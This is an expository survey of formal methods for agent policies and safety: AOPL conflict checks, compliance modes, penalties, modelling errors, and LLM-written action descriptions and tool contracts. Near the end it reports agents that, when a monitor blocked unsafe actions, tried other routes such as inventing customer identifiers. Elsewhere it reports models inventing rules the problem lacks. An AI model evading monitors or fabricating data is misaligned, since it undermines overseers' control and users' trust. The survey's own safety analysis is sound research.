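In 2023, Inclezan developed a method for finding three kinds of fault in an AOPL policy.

A policy is inconsistent if it both permits and forbids an action in the same state. If d1 and d2 were strict, the program would have no answer set when the gate is open and someone is trapped. A search for accidents that included this policy would miss every path through that state. Inclezan's translation avoids the problem by treating the rules as data. Each rule has a label, and the program determines which rules apply, so a permission and a prohibition can appear together without a contradiction. The program reports the two conflicting rules in their original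 English wording.

The wording helps because whoever translates a policy into logic may know less about the domain than the policy's author. In one example, a military officer may not command a mission they authorized, but a colonel may. Gelfond and Lobo assumed that both rules allow exceptions and that the one about colonels prevails. Inclezan would instead show the policy's author both sentences and ask for a decision.

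A policy is underspecified if it neither permits nor forbids an action. The program reports whether the policy has no rules about the action or has rules whose conditions are false. In the second case, it also lists those conditions. A policy is ambiguous if two defeasible rules conflict and neither prevails, as in the cell without the preference.

AOPL does not connect permissions with obligations, so Inclezan also checks for conflicts between them. If the emergency rule were "obl(start) if Trapped", the operator would have to start the arm without being permitted to, and the policy would still be consistent under AOPL's definition. Inclezan ranks this as the most urgent kind of conflict. Each of these checks covers one action in one state, so a policy author has to repeat them for every state that might matter.

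### How strictly an agent complies

Once a model contains violations, a planner needs to know how to treat them. Inclezan, Harders and Tummala, in *A Framework for Defining Behavior Modes in Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, define five modes, each with conditions that a plan must meet and an order of priorities among the plans that meet them:

| Mode | Conditions | Priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Paranoid | every action explicitly permitted, all obligations met, no conflicts between the two | shortest plan |
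| Cautious | no violations | largest share of explicitly permitted actions, then fewest conflicts, then shortest plan |
| Pragmatic | no violations | shortest plan, then largest share of explicitly permitted actions, then fewest conflicts |
| Lazy | all obligations met | smallest share of forbidden actions, then shortest plan, then largest share of explicitly permitted actions |
| Non-conforming | none | shortest plan |

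They tested the modes on a car in a city grid and on an agent moving through a building. The building's description separates what is possible from what is permitted. The agent cannot enter a room that is not adjacent, and it normally must not enter a room that is on fire.

In the eleven traffic scenarios, no plan satisfied the paranoid mode, because traffic rules mostly forbid actions and rarely permit any explicitly. The cautious, pragmatic and lazy plans always had the same length. Ignoring the rules shortened the plan by one to three steps in nine scenarios. Average planning times ranged from about 2 to 30 seconds.

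The differences were larger in the building. In one scenario, a compliant plan took seven steps and a non-compliant plan took two. In another, the cautious agent took ten steps when four would have been enough, because it went out of its way to unlock a door, an action the policy explicitly permits. Plans padded in this way score higher when compliance is measured as a percentage. The problem is worse in the lazy mode, where a ten-step plan with two forbidden actions scores better than a four-step plan with one.

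Inclezan and colleagues also suggest using the modes to simulate people. Designers of the cell could model a visitor who takes the shortest route even where signs forbid it, and check whether the cell's safety depends on visitors obeying the signs.

### Penalties for violations

Counting violations treats a minor one like a grave one. Tummala (2023), in *Penalization Framework For Autonomous Agents Using Answer Set Programming*, proposed giving each violation between one and three penalty points. Tummala and Inclezan (2025), in *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, turned the idea into an extension of AOPL with statements such as

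    penalty(d1, 3)

An agent incurs the penalty at each step where the rule applies and the agent breaks it, either by doing something forbidden or by failing to do something obligatory. Unlike the soft requirements in the Shuttle planner, these penalties come with a record of which rules a plan breaks. But breaking a rule that has no penalty statement incurs no penalty. Tummala had raised the question of a default penalty for such cases.

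The planner normally minimizes penalties first and travel time second, but reverses that order in an emergency. For one trip, the normal plan waited for a stopped school bus and took 67 time units, with no penalties. The emergency plan took 30 units and incurred 15 penalty points, partly for passing a "Do not enter" sign and driving at 45 mph where the limit was 15.

In an emergency, saving a single time unit outweighs any number of penalty points. Tummala and Inclezan therefore give violations that could harm people a special high penalty and add a constraint that rejects any plan incurring it. If every plan would harm someone, the constraint rejects them all, so they suggest replacing it in such cases with an instruction to minimize the harm.

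The protection is limited by the rules that carry the high penalty. In one emergency scenario, pedestrians are crossing at a junction. An earlier planner that ignored policies drove on without stopping, whereas the new one stops. But its plan has the car approach the junction at 85 mph where the limit is 25 mph. The plan satisfies the rule about stopping, but a real car would need room to brake.

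Penalties can also correct a controller trained by trial and error. Retraining it whenever someone adds a rule is slow and expensive. *ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning* (Adam and Eiter, 2025) instead uses answer set programming to compute an emergency plan that avoids violations within a chosen horizon, or minimizes the penalties for them.

### Acceptable states and transitions

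AOPL attaches permissions to actions. Sergot's extension of C+ can also declare states unacceptable:

    not-permitted Open ∧ Running

States and transitions are "green" if they are acceptable and "red" if they are not. They are green by default, except that a transition from a green state to a red state is red. In the cell, this single law makes it unacceptable to start the arm while the gate is open or to open the gate while the arm is running. It also covers starting the arm and opening the gate in the same step, which the AOPL rule d1 misses because the gate is still closed beforehand. However, the colour applies to the whole step, so it does not show which person was at fault.

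Sergot illustrates the rule with a bank account that must not be overdrawn. Withdrawing 20 euros from a balance of 10 is red, because it leads from a green state to a red one. Depositing 10 euros when the balance is −20 is green, although the account stays overdrawn.

The states have to be coloured before the transitions. If we started by assuming that the withdrawal is green, a balance of 10 could not be green, because a green transition would lead from it to a red state. A balance of 20 could not be green either, because a withdrawal leads from it to 10. Repeating the argument would make every balance unacceptable, however large.

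In another example, two trains share a single-track tunnel, and neither may enter unless the other has just come out. A solver can confirm that no green transition leads from a state without a collision to a collision, so by induction the trains never collide if both obey the rule. However, if the trains are waiting at opposite ends, neither may enter, and both wait forever.

Remaining in a collision is also green, or acceptable, by default. In the cell, leaving the arm running behind an open gate would be green too, unless the author added an obligation to stop it.

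### Obligations that outlast the action

Some duties begin with an action and continue after it. Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap (2026), in *Obligation-Producing Actions in Situation Calculus*, use the example of a person who unlocks a door and then has to see that it is locked again. They add a fluent O(s′, s), which is true when everything obligatory in situation s is fulfilled in situation s′. A condition φ is obligatory in s if it is true in all such situations:

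    Oblg(φ, s) means: for every s′, O(s′, s) → φ is true in s′

Suppose opening the gate creates an obligation to have it closed. The gate is then open in the actual situation but closed in every situation that O picks out, so the unfulfilled duty does not create a contradiction.

Kalala and colleagues treat obligations like other fluents, so they persist until an action ends them, and regression can determine which obligations exist after a sequence of actions. An AOPL obligation applies only while its condition is true, so a policy writer who wants it to last has to add a fluent that records it. The duty to lock the door has no deadline. Someone who has left it unlocked for an hour can still fulfil the duty later, so a safety rule would also need a time limit.

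### Should an agent be able to break rules?

One objection is that an agent that can represent violations may choose them. No plan will include starting the arm with the gate open if the planner's model makes that impossible, but if the model only forbids it, a changed mode or a badly chosen penalty is enough to allow it into a plan.

In *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) reply that an intelligent agent should be able to disobey. They argue that constraints can cover every situation exactly only in small, controlled environments, and that elsewhere following a rule can be wrong. For example, if a blind person tells a robot guide dog to cross because the light is green, the robot should refuse when it detects a car running the red light.

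A justified violation can look the same as an unjustified one. A driverless taxi may speed because its passenger needs urgent medical care, or just to arrive sooner. Slavkovik and colleagues therefore propose that a monitoring system record every violation and check the agent's reasons against the evidence. If the justification holds up, the system waives the sanction but keeps the record; otherwise it treats the case as ordinary disobedience. The proposal is conceptual and untested, and it assumes that the monitor makes no mistakes. Because the system acts after the violation, it cannot prevent any injury the violation causes.

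The objection is strongest for machines like the arm, whose fenced cell is close to a small, controlled environment. But it applies to the agent's choices, not to the contents of the model. Sergot separates the question of whether a system should disable forbidden actions from the question of which actions are forbidden. Designers can add the constraint `:- violation(A,T).` to the arm's planner and leave it out of the search for accidents.

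If a policy allows an emergency exception, the agent must not be able to declare the emergency itself. Tummala and Inclezan leave that decision to the agent's controller, but Inclezan and colleagues mention an architecture in which the agent may switch modes on its own. In the cell, Trapped should depend on a signal the arm's software cannot produce, such as a key turned by a rescuer.

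## Writing the action description and checking it against the world

Visitors can rely on a proof that the cell is safe only if the model includes every step the real cell can take. A missing step may be the one that leads to an accident, while extra steps cause only false alarms.

### Errors that hide accidents

Most modelling errors are missing actions, missing exogenous events, wrong effects or false assumptions:

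| Error | Example in the cell | Result |
|---|---|---|
| missing action | the description omits the start button on a technician's remote control | hides accidents |
| missing exogenous event | the description omits that the interlock can break | hides accidents |
| wrong effect | "stop" always stops the arm, although a worn relay can prevent it | hides accidents |
| wrong effect | opening the gate leaves the power on, although a switch cuts it | false alarms |
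| false assumption | the arm moves only when its motor has power, although it can sink under its own weight | hides accidents |

Leaving out an action or an event only removes arrows from the graph, so it can hide an accident but cannot cause a false alarm. If a program computes the controller from the description, though, leaving out "stop" makes the controller needlessly restrictive. A wrong effect replaces the correct arrow with another one, so it can hide an accident or cause a false alarm. False assumptions usually hide accidents, because people make assumptions to narrow down what can happen. The most extreme example is a requirement written as a static law, which excludes the accident itself.

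An author who is unsure whether an action has an effect should allow both outcomes. In the language C, "stop may cause ¬Running" is safer than "stop causes ¬Running" until someone has tested the relay.

Logs of real operation can reveal steps missing from the action description. If the logged actions and observations fit no path in the model, either the log omits something that happened or the description lacks a step that the machine took. But logs cover only what has already happened, and designers want to find possible accidents before they happen.

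### A car door that unlocks in a skid

False assumptions are hard to notice because they often hold under ordinary conditions. *Anticipating Accidents through Reasoned Simulation* (Innes, Ireland and colleagues, 2023) combines logic with a driving simulator to look for them. It starts from System-Theoretic Process Analysis, in which engineers list possible losses, the hazards that lead to them and the control actions that could cause those hazards. The method is systematic but informal, so it does not check the engineers' assumptions automatically.

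Their example is a controller for car doors. A passenger could fall out if a door opens while the car is moving, and could be trapped in a burning car if the doors stay locked after it stops. The doors should therefore be locked exactly when the car is moving. The controller cannot observe the car's motion directly, so it relies on pulses from sensors on the wheels. The proof that it meets the requirement has four links:

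    car moving ↔ wheels turning        (road)
    wheels turning ↔ wheel pulses      (sensors)
    wheel pulses ↔ lock signal         (controller)
    lock signal ↔ doors locked         (locks)

The third link is the controller's own rule, and the other three are assumptions. Engineers routinely plan for the sensors or the locks to fail, but if the first assumption is false, the doors unlock at the wrong time even though every component works as designed.

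Innes and colleagues wrote the proof as a logic program with both classical and default negation. The program has no actions or time steps, so it leaves out any delay between a pulse and the lock's response. It counts the requirement as met if it cannot derive a violation. Deleting the first assumption would therefore have been misleading, because with no link between the wheels and the car, the program could not derive from still wheels that the car was moving, and so would have found no violation.

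Instead, they replaced the assumption with a contrary one, that the wheels do not turn while the car moves. The program could then prove that the doors of a moving car are unlocked. This is the same idea as giving a planner the unsafe state as its goal.

Logic alone cannot determine whether a car can move while its wheels are not turning. Innes and colleagues tested this in CARLA, a self-driving car simulator, and selected eight physical factors that might matter, including tyre friction, wheel torque and road friction. The assumption failed when the car was moving and the road's friction coefficient dropped from 1.0 to 0.5 or less. The car then skids, the pulses stop, and the controller unlocks the doors.

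The study was a proof of concept. Innes and colleagues worked out by hand which simulator settings correspond to "moving" and "turning", and they constructed the skid with the logical result in mind. The answer was fairly predictable because they based the example on a textbook case about aircraft brakes that resembles an Airbus accident in Warsaw. The study therefore does not show that the method would find a condition nobody had suspected. Simulation can also refute an assumption only if the programmers included the relevant physics.

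Although they did not use an action language, it is easy to describe the car in B:

    drive causes Moving
    drive causes Turning
    skid causes ¬Turning if Moving
    Locked if Turning
    ¬Locked if ¬Turning

From a parked car, a search for "moving and not locked" finds the accident in two steps, drive and skid. If the author also includes the assumption about the road, as the static laws "Turning if Moving" and "¬Turning if ¬Moving", no state contains a moving car with wheels that aren't turning. Skid then has no result while the car is moving, and the search no longer finds the accident. A false law can therefore hide a dangerous event that the author described correctly elsewhere. Each static law is worth testing the way Innes and colleagues tested theirs, by supposing that it is false, letting the solver find an accident, and asking an engineer whether that accident could happen.

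### Language models as authors

Writing an action description takes time and training. Ishay and Lee (2025), in *LLM+AL*, gave the job to a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Starting from a problem in English, the model goes through four stages:

1. It names the objects, fluents and actions.
2. It lists the relevant knowledge in English, including common sense that the problem leaves out, such as the fact that a boat changes its location when it crosses a river.
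3. It translates this knowledge and the question into the action language BC+.
4. It revises the result using the output of the solver Cplus2ASP.

The revision starts by running the solver on the rules without a question, which exposes syntax errors and contradictions. The model then writes small test questions and predicts whether each has a solution. For instance, crossing the river with too many people in the boat should have no solution. The model compares its predictions with the solver's answers and corrects the rules or the questions.

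Ishay and Lee tested the system on 30 puzzles. Seventeen were versions of a puzzle in which missionaries and cannibals cross a river in a small boat, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. McCarthy had proposed most of the variations in 1998 to test whether a program can take in new facts, for example that only one missionary and one cannibal can row. The other 13 were versions of the Towers of Hanoi, sudoku and another river-crossing puzzle.

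LLM+AL solved 15 of the 30 problems without help. This was slightly more than its underlying model, OpenAI's o1-preview, which solved 12 alone, and ChatGPT-4, which solved 13 by writing Python programs. LLM+AL's failures were also easier to repair. People could correct the other 15 descriptions with an average of about three changes each, whereas 50 rounds of feedback did not help ChatGPT-4 working without a solver.

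How a system handles unsolvable problems matters more for safety, because a machine is judged safe when no path to an unsafe state exists. o1-preview recognized all three unsolvable river puzzles, but it also declared five of the fourteen solvable ones impossible. If the goal in those five had been an unsafe state, its answers would have wrongly implied that the state was unreachable. LLM+AL uses a solver that checks every action sequence up to a given length, so its verdicts are correct for the action description up to that length, but the description may not match the puzzle.

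Self-revision raised the number of descriptions that ran without syntax errors from 7 to 26, and the number that gave correct answers from 5 to 15. It was much better at some errors than at others:

| Error | Before revision | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| faulty or missing declarations | 32 | 12 |
| missing rules | 16 | 12 |
| restrictions that the problem does not contain | 5 | 5 |
| incorrect versions of rules in the problem | 10 | 8 |
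| faulty questions | 7 | 5 |

Revision removed 28 errors, 20 of them in declarations, where the solver often reports problems. A rule with the wrong meaning produces no error message. The model's test questions can catch such a rule, but the same misunderstanding may affect both the rule and the test.

In one puzzle, the model invented a rule that the two people who can row may not be in the boat together. People soon notice such a mistake in a puzzle, because the solver fails to find a solution that should exist. In a safety check, everyone hopes the solver will find no path to an unsafe state, so nobody has a reason to look for an invented rule when it finds none. One precaution is to collect accidents that have happened in similar machines, remove from the description the protections that would have prevented them, and confirm that the solver finds each accident.

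These results come from 2024 models. Newer models are far more capable and should make fewer mistakes, but a safety check still needs evidence about the machine that does not depend on the model's understanding of it.

Language models can also simplify an existing description. In *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains*, Banihashemi, Patel and Lespérance (2025) asked GPT-4o to do this for domains written in PDDL, the standard input language of classical planners. The model might combine "book a hotel" and "book an Airbnb" into one action, merge entering a username and a password into "log in", or leave out details such as a hotel room's view. They ran each of 35 examples five times.

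GPT-4o made almost no mistakes when it only had to drop a detail. When it had to merge alternative sequences of actions, experts scored the required changes from 44% to 70%, depending on the example. It handled actions better than the fluents that go with them.

In the situation calculus, an abstraction is sound if it matches the detailed domain step for step. Banihashemi and colleagues used a plan validator, a planner and human judgement instead of checking this formally. These methods can show that the abstract domain is well formed and that a plan exists.

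Those tests would not reveal a lost hazard. In one of their examples, the correct response to "leave out the room type" also deletes the action that converts a single room into a double, which is harmless in a hotel. But leaving maintenance details out of the description of the cell may delete the fluent Intact and, with it, the action breakInterlock. The remaining plans would all still work, but none would lead to an accident.

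### Modelling the tools of software agents

Many software agents now use a language model to decide what to do. They read requests in ordinary language and call tools, such as programs that search a mailbox, change a file or run code. Like the arm's actions, tools have preconditions and effects, so one can describe them formally.

In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) used such descriptions to check agents' actions. They wrote 50 tasks in PDDL, ten of them unsolvable, and gave the agents only an English version. The tasks included stacking blocks, assigning traffic to servers and placing hospital patients. A validator checked every action against the hidden PDDL description. Some systems had to write a complete plan in advance. Others acted step by step and could inspect the current state at any time, but a single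 action with a false precondition ended the attempt.

The best system solved 78% of the solvable tasks when planning in advance, but only 40% when acting step by step. The environment does not explain the difference, since Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove that an agent that acts can always write the whole plan first and then carry it out. The agents mostly failed by attempting actions whose preconditions were false, and they had checked the state before only 7% of their actions. A second copy of the model that reviewed each step did not help because it had the same information as the first. The systems recognized that a task was unsolvable in only 32 of 360 attempts at unsolvable tasks.

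All four models were older and not trained for long reasoning, so the scores are weak evidence about current agents. The method remains useful because it detects a bad step even in a run that ends well. However, it treats every false precondition as a safety violation, whether the action is physically impossible or merely forbidden. It also has no separate definition of an unsafe state, so an agent could pass with a plan whose steps are all possible but whose result is harmful.

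Suresh Babu and Iyer (2026), in *ToolChoiceConfusion*, use tool descriptions while the agent is running. Each tool has a contract that lists the facts it requires and the facts it produces. For example, to move a dentist's appointment, the agent needs the appointment's identifier, which only the search tool produces. A program finds the shortest chain of tools that leads to the goal and shows the language model only the first tool in the chain.

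On a benchmark with 100 tools and 102 tasks, this raised the success rate from 83% to 99% and cut the text the models processed by about 90%. But the benchmark favours the method, because each task had one intended chain of tools, the contracts were correct, and the program had already chosen the tool before the language model had to. Suresh Babu and Iyer acknowledge that an incomplete contract can hide a tool the agent needs, and that the method is a poor fit for open-ended or exploratory tasks.

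The contracts resemble STRIPS operators without the list of facts to delete, so a fact stays true once a tool has produced it. If the contracts are otherwise complete and a hazard consists only of facts being true, ignoring deletions can cause false alarms but cannot make the check miss an accident, because every real sequence of calls remains possible in the model. But the contracts cannot express a hazard that depends on something being absent, such as a database without a backup. The filter also selects tools for usefulness rather than safety, so if the shortest chain to the goal includes deleting a file, the agent will see the tool for deleting files.

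### Rules learned from past behaviour

Many agents already operate under safety rules written by experts, such as "block commands that delete files". *AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that improves these rules using records of past runs that people have labelled safe or unsafe. The system collects the runs that the current rules classify wrongly. ILASP, a program that learns answer set programs from examples, then looks for the smallest combination of properties that separates the missed dangers from the false alarms. The system uses that combination to propose changes to the rules and keeps the best change if it improves the overall score. For example, the rule about deleting files might first gain an exception for temporary files, and then a second condition for deletions through a Python library.

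They tested it on agents that run code and on simulated household robots. The experts' rules for code had raised many false alarms, and those for robots had missed 35 of the 52 unsafe runs. After learning, the robot rules missed three, but the 52 are all the unsafe robot runs in the data, so this result must include runs the system had learned from. A separate test, in which the system learned from 70% of the runs and judged the rest, is a better guide. In that test, the rules missed about one in twelve unsafe runs for code and one in nine for robots.

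The learned rules are easy to read, and ten practitioners rated them much easier to modify than the decisions of a language model acting as judge. But unlike an action description, they do not specify the effects of actions, so they cannot be used to predict the result of a sequence of actions. Each rule applies to a single event, and any condition on earlier events has to be included in a hand-written property.

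This is a real limitation, because, as Ma and colleagues point out, two harmless actions can be dangerous together. Reading a password file may be part of the job, and so may sending data to an outside service, but doing one after the other may leak the password. An action language needs two lines for this:

    readSecret causes HasSecret
    upload causes Leaked if HasSecret

A search for Leaked finds the sequence even if no agent has tried it. The second line is deliberately conservative, since it counts every upload after reading a secret as a leak.

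### The case for formal models of tools

An agent's tools are in some ways easier to model than a factory. Their number is finite, their documentation describes what they do, and modelers can run them in a test environment to check the description. The software that passes the agent's calls to its tools can also enforce any precondition on them. In the cell, "impossible openGate if Running" is true only if someone installs a lock, but programmers can make "impossible upload if HasSecret" true for an agent with a few lines of code, as long as every upload goes through that software and it tracks HasSecret correctly.

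Despite these advantages, few researchers have built such models. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) surveys 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of these agents. Temporal logic was the most common formalism, with 13 studies, and action languages are not among the survey's categories. Of the work described here, only LLM+AL uses an action language. The PDDL tasks and the tool contracts also specify preconditions and effects, as action languages do. AutoSpec's only similarity to action languages is that its learner is based on logic programming.

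Dantas and colleagues regard writing the specification as the main bottleneck. On one benchmark, GPT-4o produced PDDL problems that were syntactically valid 96% of the time but had the right meaning only 25% of the time. The best specially trained model reached 34%. These figures are from older models, but they show that a description may still be wrong even if a solver accepts it.

Correct rules about single actions may not be enough either. In one study in the survey, a monitor blocked up to 94% of the unsafe actions of agents that handled customer transactions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked one route, the agents often tried another, for example by inventing customer identifiers. The study covered two models and nobody has replicated it, so Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence as very uncertain.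 But it is plausible that blocked agents look for other routes, and that is a reason to model whole sequences of actions. With a transition system, one can check whether a safe path to the goal still exists after blocking an action and, if so, offer it to the agent.

### Environments that resist a list of fluents

The main objection is that these agents work in open-ended environments, where nobody can list in advance everything that matters. A Python interpreter is a single tool, but it can delete files, send messages and start other programs. In an example from Ma and colleagues, a rule that checks for network calls misses a script that reaches the network through a separate program. They consider it infeasible to verify such agents fully before deployment, so they keep revising the rules afterward. According to the survey, existing tools can check an agent's workflow in under a second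 if it is a fixed graph, but most agents decide on their next step as they go.

Part of this objection has an answer. A description does not have to predict which step the agent will choose, because a search for accidents covers every choice, just as it covers every visitor. New files and recipients are not a fundamental obstacle either, since the situation calculus can describe objects that nobody has listed. For the interpreter, an author can write that running code may cause any change the code has the power to make. The solver will then find accidents everywhere unless something outside the agent limits that power. If the code runs in a sandbox without a network connection, the author can leave "Leaked" off the list of possible changes. The proof then depends on the sandbox, just as the cell's proof depends on the lock, so someone has to test the sandbox.

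New kinds of property are harder to handle because a search cannot find a harm for which the description has no fluent. No tool reports whether an email misleads its reader or whether a change to a program will confuse the next engineer. Formal models of tools are therefore most useful for hazards that designers can name and that can occur only through a few narrow tools, such as leaked passwords, deleted backups and unapproved payments. If an agent has an unrestricted interpreter and no sandbox, a model of its tools can still help find accidents, but a search that finds none is weak evidence that the agent is safe.
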